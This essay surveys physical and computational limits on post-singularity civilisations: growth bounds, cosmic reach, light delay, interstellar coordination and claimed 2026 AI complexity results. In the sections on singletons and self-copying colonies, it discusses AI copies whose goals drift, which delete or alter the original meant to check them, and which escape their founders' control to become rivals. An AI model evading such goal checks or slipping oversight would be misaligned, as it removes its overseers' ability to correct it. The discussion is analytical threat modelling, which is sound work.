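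In practice, growth would slow even more. Most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a disc about 1,000 light-years thick. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the group reaches new stars only at the sides, and the rate drops to 2/t. After the group has filled the galaxy, it gains very little until its ships reach other galaxies. The cube law holds again only over distances above about 300 million light-years, where matter is spread fairly evenly.

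Better technology could make output grow faster than resources for a while. For example, if chips can improve by about five more orders of magnitude, that allows another 17 doublings, after which this source of growth also ends.

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, shows with a simpler calculation that even ordinary growth is temporary. At 2% a year the world economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth at the present rate therefore can't last another 8,200 years, which is less time than people have already been farming.

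Karnofsky also estimates that an economy that doubled every year would hit the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. These figures assume the group can use the whole galaxy, but light travels only 250 light-years in 250 years. If we count just the roughly 140,000 stars within reach, the first figure falls only to about 205 years, because exponential growth quickly makes up for even a large difference in resources.

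A growing civilization would run out of energy long before it ran out of atoms. Karnofsky cites an estimate that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. In that time, light leaving Earth now would have reached only a small part of the galaxy.

Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* responds to readers who asked why people couldn't keep making life better without using more material. Their objection resembles Abbot and Malani's point that economic output is a sum of prices. They are right that no law of physics sets a maximum price, so the calculation does not prove that economic value must stop growing. Karnofsky had already accepted that several economies per atom might be imaginable, but only after a transformation far greater than any in history. The 3/t bound is firmer because it applies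 to matter and energy, regardless of what anybody thinks they are worth.

### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Over billions of years, another limit takes over. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Astronomers attribute this to dark energy, a form of energy that seems to fill empty space. If a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with now, light that leaves today can only ever reach galaxies whose present distance is less than

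D = ∫ c dt / a(t)

summed from now into the infinite future. If space merely coasted outwards at a steady rate, this would grow without limit and light would eventually reach everything. But with exponential expansion, a = e^(Ht), the sum comes to c/H, which is finite. Each year the light crosses another light-year of space, but that light-year makes up a smaller and smaller part of the stretching gap.

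In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the farthest reachable distance at 16.5 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Some of them are receding faster than light because the space between us and them grows by more than a light-year each year, not because they move through space that fast. A light signal sent today can still reach them, because the space behind it also expands and carries it farther from us.

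A ship that maintains a fraction F of light speed can travel F times as far as light could and reach F³ times as many galaxies, so at a tenth of light speed it can reach only a thousandth as many. It needs thrust to maintain its speed, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting ship. Ord estimates that coasting can cut the distance by as much as half. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes, which coast, travel about 4 billion light-years. If they stopped to refuel and accelerate again along the way, they could go about twice as far and reach roughly eight times as many galaxies.

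Anything leaving the Milky Way from our part of it must also start at about 0.2% of light speed or more, or it will fall back. The Parker Solar Probe's record is only a third of that speed.

Every year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, which is only about one in every 5 billion of those now reachable. Waiting a million years loses 0.02% of the total, 100 million years loses 2% and a billion years loses about a fifth. Ord reckons that a delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships slightly faster or the launch slightly safer. A group that could raise its speed from 50% to 51% of light speed would gain about 6% more galaxies, enough to justify waiting some 300 million years. The 18,000 years needed to make antimatter would put about three galaxies in every million out of reach. A group with rivals might not be able to wait.

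In about 150 billion years, a civilisation that has stayed in the Local Group will be able to reach only the group's 55 galaxies. Ships that leave now at light speed could get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% of them within 100 billion. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so many would still be shining when the ships arrived.

### A limit on all future computing

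The same expansion limits how much any one civilisation could ever compute. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman imagined self-copying machines that spread outwards at nearly light speed, turn all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe never gets back, so only an eighth of the reachable volume is useful. The radiation that does get back loses energy on the way, because expansion stretches the light. They conclude that the group could collect 1/64 of the energy in the matter within reach, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Adding up their own formula for the losses gives about three times as much, which is a small difference for a number this size.

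To turn the energy into computing they use Landauer's limit, which makes erasing a bit cheaper at lower temperatures. In an accelerating universe there is a lowest possible temperature without constant refrigeration, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, because the edge of the reachable region gives off a very faint glow. At that temperature the energy pays for

1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

This is close to the number of operations that the whole universe could have performed so far, which Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* at no more than 10¹²⁰, on 10⁹⁰ bits.

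The group would have to wait for space to cool to get close to this total. At today's 2.7 kelvins, the same energy would erase only about 10⁹⁰ bits, and Ord calculates that the background radiation will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to its minimum. The group would then have to compute extremely slowly to keep its machines from warming up, and Ord doubts that any hardware could work reliably in such cold. Reversible computing would again allow more steps for each bit erased.

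Krauss and Starkman conclude that computing power cannot keep doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years. That is 400 doublings, enough to turn one bit into about 10¹²⁰. Their limit is sound but very generous, because a group whose computing doubled every year would reach the limit set by the Sun's output within decades, and the 3/t bound would limit its growth from then on.

All these figures for the far future depend on dark energy staying as it is. Cosmologists describe it by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy never changes. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of that. Any fixed value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave most of the universe permanently out of reach, and a value below −1 would make the limit on computing much stricter. In 2024 and 2025, results from DESI, a large galaxy survey, gave inconclusive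 evidence that dark energy may be weakening. If it eventually faded away, the expansion would stop accelerating, and a group could in principle reach any galaxy given enough time.

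## Holding one group together across light-years

If a post-singularity group settled other stars, its members would have to wait years for news of each other.

| Distance | Signal one way | Question and answer | The same wait for a mind a million times faster than a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 11 to 84 years |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |
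| 10 light-years | 10 years | 20 years | 20 million years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years | 200 billion years |

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson thought that 2,000 subjective years was a long time for one polity to wait for an answer, and called 20 million "just ridiculous".

A group could instead slow its experience of time. Reiss (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, suggests moving a whole civilisation onto ships that travel at nearly the speed of light, so that travellers would not return to find that everyone at home had aged far more than they had. Machines could make long waits bearable with far fewer resources by thinking slowly. To minds running a million times slower than a human, a message would seem to cross the galaxy in 37 days, about as long as a letter took to cross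 the Atlantic by sailing ship. But any rival thinking at human speed would have 100,000 years to act before the message arrived.

### What the delay rules out

A treaty that needed ten rounds of offers would take 85 years to negotiate with the nearest star. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012), which builds on the novelist Olaf Stapledon's idea of a commonwealth of worlds, favours a federation for the planets of one solar system. It considers any unified government between stars far more doubtful because of the communication delay.

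Help would come late too. If a colony at distance d calls for help and the ships travel at speed v, they arrive after

T = d/c + d/v

If a colony 10 light-years away rebelled, the news would take 10 years to reach the government, and ships sent at half of light speed to crush the rebellion would take another 20 to arrive. In those 30 years, a small colony whose industry doubled every year could grow a billionfold. The government could station a fleet there beforehand, but then it would depend on the fleet's loyalty.

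A group spread across distant galaxies may never get answers from some of them, however long it waits. Krauss and Starkman's machines could send energy home from only an eighth of the reachable volume. The same limit applies to messages, so a group that settled all of that volume at nearly light speed would never hear from the other seven eighths. A reply to a colony's report would have to cross the distance a third time, so only colonies in 1/27 of the volume could ever receive one. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) also finds that a group expanding at almost light speed would never hear from most of its colonies. At half of light speed, about 30% of the settled volume could report back, but the group would settle only an eighth as much.

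### The argument that intelligence stays local

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, uses light delay to argue against a "singleton", a single superintelligence so far ahead that it can effectively counter anything its opponents could do. To stay ahead, it has to predict each rival's actions far enough in advance to cover both the rival's reaction time and the travel time of its own signals. It therefore has to predict further ahead as it spreads out. For many problems, the computation required grows so fast that a huge increase in computing power improves the forecast only slightly, and distant computers return their results too late to help.

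Takahashi uses two theorems about computer networks to argue that stationing copies everywhere in advance wouldn't solve the problem of distance. One is the CAP theorem, which proves that a network with a broken link can't guarantee both a prompt answer and a consistent one. Suppose two colonies keep a shared record of who owns which asteroid, and the link between them breaks. When a miner asks for an asteroid, the local colony can answer at once and risk contradicting the other colony, or it can wait for the link to return. Links between stars are in effect broken for years at a time, because signals take that long to arrive.

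The other theorem, called FLP after its three discoverers, shows that computers cannot guarantee agreement in a finite time if even one might fail. It applies less well here because it assumes that a message may take any length of time, so nobody can tell a dead computer from a slow one. Light delay is long but predictable, so if a computer near the closest star hasn't answered a message after nine years, something is wrong. Takahashi accepts that a network can often overcome both problems if it can wait long enough.

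The argument is weak on Earth, where a reply from the far side takes 0.13 seconds. That delay matters to a trading firm, but building a factory or moving an army takes far longer, so one agent could probably span the planet. The argument is much stronger between stars, because nobody could run every colony from one place. But it is about speed, and a copy of the agent at a distant star could react as fast as any rival there. Whether the copies amounted to one group would depend on whether they kept the same goals.

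### Copies that agree without talking

Identical copies with stable goals might need no messages at all. Let π be the rule that turns what a copy has seen into what it does:

action = π(what this copy has seen)

Two copies with the same π and the same information will do the same thing however far apart they are. Before they leave, they can also agree on standing rules for dividing up the work. For example, each colony might settle only the stars nearest to it, or start building its part of a telescope on a fixed date so that the pieces fit together.

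Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how rulers might keep such a rule fixed. They would train an AI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, put it in charge of the army and police, and store copies of it in many places. The working copies would go on learning, so the rulers would reload the original from time to time to check that their goals hadn't changed. The paper compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. A ship could carry a copy of the original for the same purpose.

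This would also avoid the problem, raised in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), of passing on management and technical knowledge between generations on long missions.

Accidental copying errors are easy to control. Suppose a mind takes up a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits, and one bit in a billion flips each year. A single copy would pick up 8,000 errors a year. If the colony keeps five copies and once a year resets every bit to the majority value, an error gets through only when at least three copies have the same bit wrong. That would happen about once in 12 trillion years if the errors were independent. A fault in the checking software could still corrupt all five copies.

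The checks work only while the colony wants them to. A colony that came to prefer other goals could delete the original, or alter it before the next ship left. Even a small risk of this compounds over many generations of colonies. If settlers spread in hops of 10 light-years, the colonies at the far edge of the galaxy would be 7,500 generations from home. If one founding in a thousand changed the goals and its descendants inherited the change, only about one in 1,800 of those colonies would still have the original goals. If the rate were one in a million, more than 99% would.

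Local learning causes trouble even if π never changes. A copy that has watched its neighbours build weapons will act differently from one that hasn't, and each can predict the other only as well as it can guess what the other has seen. Copies with the same goals can still go to war because they disagree about what is happening. Freezing their goals wouldn't prevent this, and it would stop them from correcting any mistakes in those goals.

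Copies also share weaknesses. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a civilisation too large to coordinate should not go extinct, even from external causes, because its parts develop faster than they can communicate. Identical copies lose much of that protection because a computer virus that corrupted one could corrupt them all, and it could travel between them at the speed of light.

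Some colonies would also be much richer than others. Sirius gives off about 25 times as much light as the Sun, and Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, gives off about a six-hundredth as much. A colony that could use all of its star's output would have about 15,000 times as much power at Sirius as at Proxima.

Whether this would divide the copies depends on what they want. If they all want as much scientific knowledge as possible, wherever it is, the colony at Proxima should welcome its twin's success. If each wants to stay in power itself, they are rivals, because each wants power for a different individual. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his mind, and suggests that such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone, but I doubt it.

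 Stalin had colleagues shot because they might become rivals, and every copy would know exactly what the others were capable of.

### Whether anyone would want an interstellar empire

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations would try to hold so much territory. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars without limit, with a "city-state", which stays compact and makes the best use of nearby resources. Beyond a certain size, delay, noise and limited bandwidth make a civilisation less efficient. A compact civilisation could also go a very long time without running short of energy. Fusion in stars releases less than 1% of their mass as energy, and Ćirković points out that the gravity of a dead star or black hole could supply at least ten times as much.

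He also argues that an empire endangers its own citizens, because forces built for conquest can be turned on them. He thinks disregard for the limits of resources and communication contributed to the fall of every empire in history, though he admits that history is his weakest evidence.

His main argument is that animals spread because natural selection rewards it, and he expects designed minds to lose the urge. But selection needs only things that copy themselves with occasional changes, which would include self-copying colonies. As with Corbet's bored explorers, a single exception would be enough. Ćirković mentions that city-states might hold back a would-be empire, but they would have to do so across the same light-years.

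Ćirković is more convincing about government than about settlement, because colonies can multiply without obeying anyone. Tim Freeman made this point to Henson, though he expected the colonies to end up as "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* argues that a ruler could not hope to control colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. An AI ruler need not die, so its reach would depend instead on how quickly its colonies changed.

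### Whether settled stars could be defended

Forethought argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. How people first divided them up, whether by auction or by finders keepers, would then shape what happened afterwards, even if the owners later traded some.

Defenders have large advantages. Invaders have to slow down, which takes a lot of fuel and is hard to hide. Projectiles don't, but defenders can push them off course. Suppose defenders spot a projectile travelling at half the speed of light 30 days before impact, and their lasers reach it 20 days before impact. Changing its sideways speed by 6 metres per second would make it miss an Earth-sized planet. Even using only the pressure of light, this would take several million times less energy than launching the projectile did. However, the lasers would need to be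 well to one side of its path, and the projectile could steer back while it had fuel.

Faster projectiles give less warning. A projectile launched from 10 light-years away at half the speed of light arrives 10 years after the light from its launch. At 99% of light speed, it arrives 37 days after that light.

A laser beam gives no warning, but attackers have to aim it using old information. From 10 light-years away, they would see their target as it was 10 years ago, and the beam would take another 10 years to arrive. A space habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second during those 20 years could be 630,000 kilometres from where they expected it. A planet or a whole Dyson swarm couldn't dodge this way.

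Suppose two groups have swarms around stars like the Sun, and one group uses a laser to beam its star's entire output at the other's swarm. If the swarm absorbed it all, it would have to radiate twice as much heat as before. A swarm built to run at 27 °C would warm to about 84 °C on average, roughly the temperature at which today's AI chips start to slow themselves down, and the side facing the beam would be hotter. Mirrors tuned to the laser's colour would reflect much of the beam, and the attackers would have no power for anything else during the attack.

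Wrecking a neighbour's star system therefore looks easier than capturing it, which supports Forethought's view that conquest would be rare. But owners who can't be conquered may still have reason to fear each other. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) notes that civilisations can do little to verify each other's assurances across interstellar distances without a visit. Forethought suggests that AIs could enforce treaties if both sides could check that the other's military AIs were loyal to the agreement. Between stars, each side would need inspectors living in the other's system, and would have to trust them after decades away. Digital signatures on the inspectors' reports would prove who sent them but not that they were true.

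Forethought expects early values to have a good chance of lasting, partly because rulers who secure ten years in power can use that time to secure the next twenty. That works for a ruler who is present, but one who is 10 light-years away would wait the full twenty years for one reply. Distance and strong defences would protect a colony's values from outsiders, including the group that founded it, but would not stop the colony from changing them itself.

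### The people left behind

People who stayed on Earth would lose their leverage over a self-sufficient ship soon after it left, because it would no longer need anything they could withhold. The group's leaders would lose control of the ship almost as quickly. They would have to choose its goals before launch, and any mistake could turn it into a rival with a brighter star than their own. A group that cared strongly about staying united might decide not to send anyone.

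None of this would free people on Earth from the part of the group that stayed in the solar system, which would be only minutes or hours away by radio. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could use unclaimed resources in the solar system to turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority without fighting anyone. It suggests delaying widespread settlement to keep options open. By Ord's figures, we would lose very little by waiting, but the delay would have to bind everyone, because a single self-copying ship could start settling the galaxy, and only a faster ship could catch it.

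## Could a superintelligence find a way round known physics?

Light delay, waste heat and the range of a spaceship are hard limits only if today's physics is right. Vinge suspected that some barriers people regard as fixed are misconceptions, and a superintelligence might be better than people at identifying them.

### An argument from 1997

Members of the Extropians mailing list had argued about this a year before Benford and Vinge's exchange. In *Constraints on the "singularity"*, Naam (1997) asked where growth would level off if minds after the singularity had to obey the strictest limits physicists knew. He suggested that quantum mechanics limits how small a machine's parts can be and that light speed limits how fast a group can spread or think. Clemmensen (1997) replied that getting enough matter would be a much more severe limit than light speed.

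Yudkowsky (1997) rejected the whole approach in another reply. He was then 18 and an enthusiast for the singularity, though he later co-wrote a book warning about it. He challenged the list to name a physical limit that he couldn't get round himself, let alone a superintelligence. He wrote that a computer could be as dense as anyone liked if it contained enough matter with negative mass to cancel out its weight. He also argued that the universe's computing power was infinite, because physical quantities have endless digits and a clever being might calculate with all of them. Superintelligences could "infest the entire Universe in zero time, and finish before they started", he claimed, because general relativity makes the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary".

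Sandberg (1997) answered that the challenge was useful only if Yudkowsky stuck to known physics or likely extensions of it, because otherwise Yudkowsky could always win by invoking "the pink unicorn force". Sandberg argued that negative matter would make space unstable, since empty space could lower its energy by turning into it. Quantum mechanics seems to rule out using endless digits. Relativity fixes the speed of light at every point, and although some of its solutions contain shortcuts through time, there is no reason to think we live in one of them. In another message, Sandberg used Bekenstein's limit on memory to show that computing power can't become infinite in a finite region.

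Sandberg also objected to forecasts that rely on the abilities of unknowable future beings, arguing that enough hand-waving can get round any law of nature. Yudkowsky replied that the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed a limit. By his rule of "One flaw, no law", a single loophole in known physics would make the limit only a practical one, which a superintelligence might overcome by being a better engineer than we are.

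Clemmensen agreed that "all bets are off" if a superintelligence finds a way round the limits people see, but said he would ignore new physics until he saw compelling experimental evidence. Naam complained that this was a refusal to face the question.

Yudkowsky was right to ask whether a limit has exceptions, but the ones he proposed were too small to be useful.

### How large the loopholes are

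Negative energy exists in tiny amounts. *Constraints on the Singularity* (Clark, 1997) explains how two mirrors can produce it. Even empty space contains faint fluctuations, and some don't fit between mirrors that are very close together, so the gap holds less energy than the space outside. Yudkowsky advised putting the computer in this gap.

For perfect mirrors a distance d apart, the energy in the gap is

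E = −π²ħc / 720d³

per square metre. With a gap of 10 nanometres, that is equivalent to a mass of about −5 × 10⁻²¹ kilograms. Two sheets of carbon one atom thick, which are about the lightest mirrors imaginable, would weigh 300 trillion times as much. The computer would be heavier with the mirrors than without them.

Sandberg wrote that, apart from this exception, relativity's "energy conditions" appear to rule out negative energy. But physicists add these conditions to relativity as assumptions about matter, so the conditions can't show that every exception must be small. The physicists Larry Ford and Thomas Roman gave a better argument in the 1990s, when they showed that for simple quantum fields, the more negative the energy is, the less time it can last.

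Measuring a physical quantity cannot supply endless digits either. Reading a pointer's position on a one-metre scale to the width of an atom gives ten digits. Reading it to the Planck length, below which present theories of space stop working, would give 35.

Yudkowsky relied on the Tipler cylinder for time travel. Under relativity, a traveller could return to the past by circling this spinning column, but only if it were infinitely long. Stephen Hawking showed in 1992 that a time machine built in a finite region would need negative energy.

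Even a time machine would not necessarily make computers infinitely powerful. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and John Watrous showed in 2008 that a computer able to send only a modest amount of data back in time could quickly solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a modest memory and unlimited time.

### Limits that people found before the technology

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Nielsen argued that people can learn a lot about the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies are. One of his examples was the no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982, which states that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof needed only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.

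The no-cloning theorem came out of a proposal by the physicist Nick Herbert to send messages faster than light. His scheme used entangled particles, whose measurements match however far apart they are. The receiver would have to copy a particle many times to read the message, and two groups showed that quantum mechanics doesn't allow this copying.

Another of Nielsen's examples was that anyone who could signal faster than light could also signal into the past. Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 80% of light speed, and Earth and the ship each have a device that sends messages instantly. At that speed, a moving clock runs slow by a factor of 5/3.

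1. Ten years after the ship leaves, Earth sends it a message. The ship's clock has run slow, so it reads 6 years when the message arrives.
2. The crew can equally well regard themselves as at rest and Earth as moving away at 80% of light speed. By their reckoning, Earth's clocks are the slow ones.
3. So when the ship's clock reads 6 years, the crew calculate that the date on Earth is 3.6 years after departure.
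4. They send an instant reply. It reaches Earth in year 3.6, more than six years before Earth sends the message it answers.

The reply could ask Earth not to send the message, which would be a contradiction. Signals don't have to be instant for this to happen. If they travel at speed u, faster than light, a reply can arrive before the original whenever the ship's speed v satisfies

v > 2uc² / (u² + c²)

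If the signals travelled at twice light speed, the ship would have to travel at more than 80% of light speed. The required ship speed is always less than light speed, so any faster-than-light signal would work if the ship were fast enough.

The argument assumes that the device works the same way on the ship as on Earth. If every faster-than-light signal had to arrive instantly according to one particular clock, such as Earth's, no reply could arrive before the original message was sent. But that would make one state of motion special, which contradicts relativity. Experiments have found no sign of such a state, and show that light travels at the same speed in every direction to about one part in 10¹⁷.

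The claim that the past can't change is also an assumption. But anyone who proposes faster-than-light signals has to give up either that assumption or relativity, so their proposal would need much stronger evidence than an ordinary invention would.

### What a warp drive needs

Relativity limits how fast things can move through space, but not how fast space itself can stretch. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre used this to describe a bubble that would carry a ship faster than light by shrinking the space in front of it and stretching the space behind. The ship would stay still relative to the space immediately around it.

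The bubble's wall needs negative energy. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford calculated that the limits on negative energy would require the wall to be extremely thin, and that a bubble big enough for a ship would need more negative energy than the observable universe has positive energy in matter. Two years later Chris Van Den Broeck reduced this to the energy equivalent of a few times the Sun's mass, using a bubble that was microscopic on the outside but large inside. That is still far more negative energy than mirrors could supply.

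Once the bubble moves faster than light, the crew also can't steer or stop it, because no signal from them can reach its front wall. Somebody would have to prepare the route beforehand, travelling slower than light, so the first trip to any star would still take years.

In 2021, Erik Lentz described a faster-than-light bubble that apparently needed only positive energy, and newspapers reported it as a breakthrough. Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser replied that Lentz had checked the energy measured by only one set of observers. Observers moving differently would measure negative energy, and the same is true for a very wide class of warp drives.

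Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire made more lasting progress in the same year by showing that a warp drive slower than light could use ordinary energy. In 2024 Jared Fuchs and colleagues described a full example, a shell about 20 metres in radius with more than twice the mass of Jupiter. It travels at a constant speed. Because it is so massive and needs some other engine to get it moving, it is a much worse way to reach the stars than a rocket.

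### Assumptions that AI overturned

Computer scientists have their own list of limits. It included both theorems and assumptions that researchers believed mainly because nobody had managed to break them, and in 2026 it became clear how different the two were.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an assumption of this kind. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed c above zero, so adding a fixed number of switches always doubles this minimum.

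In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found a method that takes roughly

2^(n log log n / √log n)

steps, leaving out constants. The number of extra switches needed to double the work now keeps rising as the puzzle grows, so the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a stronger version of the hypothesis falls too. Many results about other hard problems lose their support, though they could still be true. Anthropic gave its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that there was a simpler one.

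OpenAI's method won't help anyone solve a real puzzle faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the method will beat the best practical programs.

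Two other assumptions were disproved that month. One was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. Anthropic's AI reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which saves less than 2% of the work for a list of a billion numbers, even if the new method has no overhead. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains notes that Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier. The main evidence he could give for these assumptions was that many people had tried to disprove them and failed.

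Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that some complexity assumptions might be false but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. That was sensible given how slowly people were making progress, but their failed attempts are weaker evidence about what a much better mathematician could do.

### Limits that AI proved

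AI also proved new limits. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately settled a conjecture about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that calculating it using only addition and multiplication takes more steps than any fixed power of the table's size. The best known methods need about 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table, far more than the proved minimum, so the proofs leave a lot of room for improvement.

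The next day OpenAI released a proof about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns, and OpenAI's AI had reduced the exponent to 9/4 in October. Many experts expected it to keep falling to 2, and Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident of that. The new proof puts the exponent at exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that this value would rule out the old conjecture that a computer can multiply matrices almost as fast as it can write down their entries.

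Gasarch gives the precise form in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Any calculation made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least

n^2.25 / 2

multiplications or divisions. For a million rows, that comes to 16 trillion, against a billion billion by the school method. No superintelligence will do better with those four operations. But the proof doesn't cover methods that work on the individual bits of the numbers, so a faster method of that sort remains possible.

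Even this very solid limit is therefore narrow and undemanding. A superintelligence multiplying large matrices would have to do only about 16 times as many multiplications as each matrix has entries.

Other proofs are much broader. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that no amount of extra computing power gets round this. A superintelligence could still answer the question for most programs it cared about.

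### Whether Nielsen's example holds

Nielsen chose Succinct Circuit Value as an example of a problem that even a dominant AI could not solve efficiently. A circuit is a network of gates that combine 0s and 1s, and its result is easy to work out one gate at a time. In the succinct version, a short program describes the circuit by saying what each numbered gate does and which others it connects to. With 200-bit gate numbers, the description could fit on a few pages while the circuit had about 10⁶⁰ gates. A computer that used the Sun's whole output and erased one bit per gate at room temperature would need about 400,000 years to evaluate them all.

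Nielsen wrote that someone had proved this problem impossible to solve efficiently on either an ordinary computer or a quantum one. He was right about ordinary computers that follow fixed steps. A time-limited version of Turing's trick shows that some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient solution. Every problem solvable in exponential time can be rewritten as a case of Succinct Circuit Value, so Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution either.

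The proof doesn't extend to quantum computers. It needs one machine to imitate another and then do the opposite. An ordinary computer can imitate a similar one with little delay, but every known general method of imitating a quantum computer takes exponentially longer, which uses up the extra time the proof relies on.

The nearest known result, which Fortnow mentions in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), is that an ordinary computer with a modest amount of memory can solve any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently, though perhaps very slowly. Somebody would also have to prove that a modest amount of memory isn't enough to solve Succinct Circuit Value, or find another way to complete Nielsen's argument. No one had done so by 1998, and the question still seems to be open.

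Nielsen is probably right, but even he, one of the best-known experts on quantum computing, listed an assumption as a theorem, which shows how easily the two get mixed up. Clark made a more common mistake on the mailing list when he wrote that a 64-qubit computer would work on all 2⁶⁴ numbers at once. Reading the result gives only one of them. Searching 2⁶⁴ possibilities with no clues takes a quantum computer about 2³² steps, and physicists have proved that it can't do much better.

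The theorem also doesn't establish Nielsen's claim that even modest cases are impossible in practice. It describes how the work grows in the worst cases, but doesn't prove that any particular circuit is hard.

### How well tested each limit is

Only experiments can support a physical law, though a proof can show what follows from it. Some limits have much better support than others, and the table lists the limits from best supported to least.

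| Limit | Main support | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of energy | Every laboratory test so far | Only across the expanding universe, where light loses energy |
| The second law of thermodynamics | Two centuries of failed perpetual-motion machines, and a statistical explanation | Tiny, brief fluctuations |
| Nothing outruns light | Particle accelerators and signals from distant stars | Strongly curved space with negative energy |
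| Heat from erasing a bit | The second law, and direct tests since 2012 | Reversible computers avoid the cost |
| Operations per joule | A theorem of quantum mechanics | Only if quantum mechanics fails |
| Heat that makes Earth uninhabitable | Well-tested radiation laws, with a threshold from climate models | The threshold could be off by a factor of two or so |
| Bekenstein's limit on memory | Theory about black holes and quantum fields | No experiment has come anywhere near it |
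| Size of the reachable universe | Measurements of how space is expanding now | Dark energy may be weakening |

Accelerators test the light-speed limit severely. The electrons in CERN's old collider had so much energy that, by the school formula ½mv², they would have moved at 640 times the speed of light. They actually moved about one part in 80 billion slower than light.

In 2011 physicists working in Italy measured neutrinos from CERN arriving 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. They asked other scientists to look for a mistake, and the cause turned out to be mainly a loose cable. A real anomaly would have to hold up under the same kind of checking, though this episode doesn't prove that the next one will also be a mistake.

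The table does not rank the limits by importance. Bekenstein's limit is poorly tested, but no plausible machine would come close to it, so it hardly matters whether the limit is exact. The light-speed limit matters more because it affects everything a group does outside the solar system.

### How much weight to give unknown physics

The best historical example for Yudkowsky's side is the Sun's source of energy. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly shone for less than 500 million years, because no known fuel could have lasted longer. It has shone for 4.6 billion years because it is powered by nuclear reactions, which nobody had yet discovered and which release millions of times more energy per kilogram than coal.

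Thomson's limit failed because he assumed he knew every source of energy, though he admitted that an unknown one would change the answer. The discovery of a new source did not overturn conservation of energy. Present knowledge also leaves much less room for a similar surprise, because fusing hydrogen already releases 0.7% of its mass as energy, and converting all of its mass would release only about 140 times more.

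New physics has often added limits. Relativity introduced a maximum speed, which Newton's laws didn't have, and quantum theory showed that an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. So a forecaster who expects new discoveries can't assume that they will all help a superintelligence.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh that physical limits may be too far away to matter, which is true of many of them. He also suggested that the constants of physics might be changing, and said that experiments had shown this for some. The evidence for such changes is weak, and atomic clocks show that the constant governing the strength of electric forces changes by less than about one part in 10¹⁷ a year, if at all.

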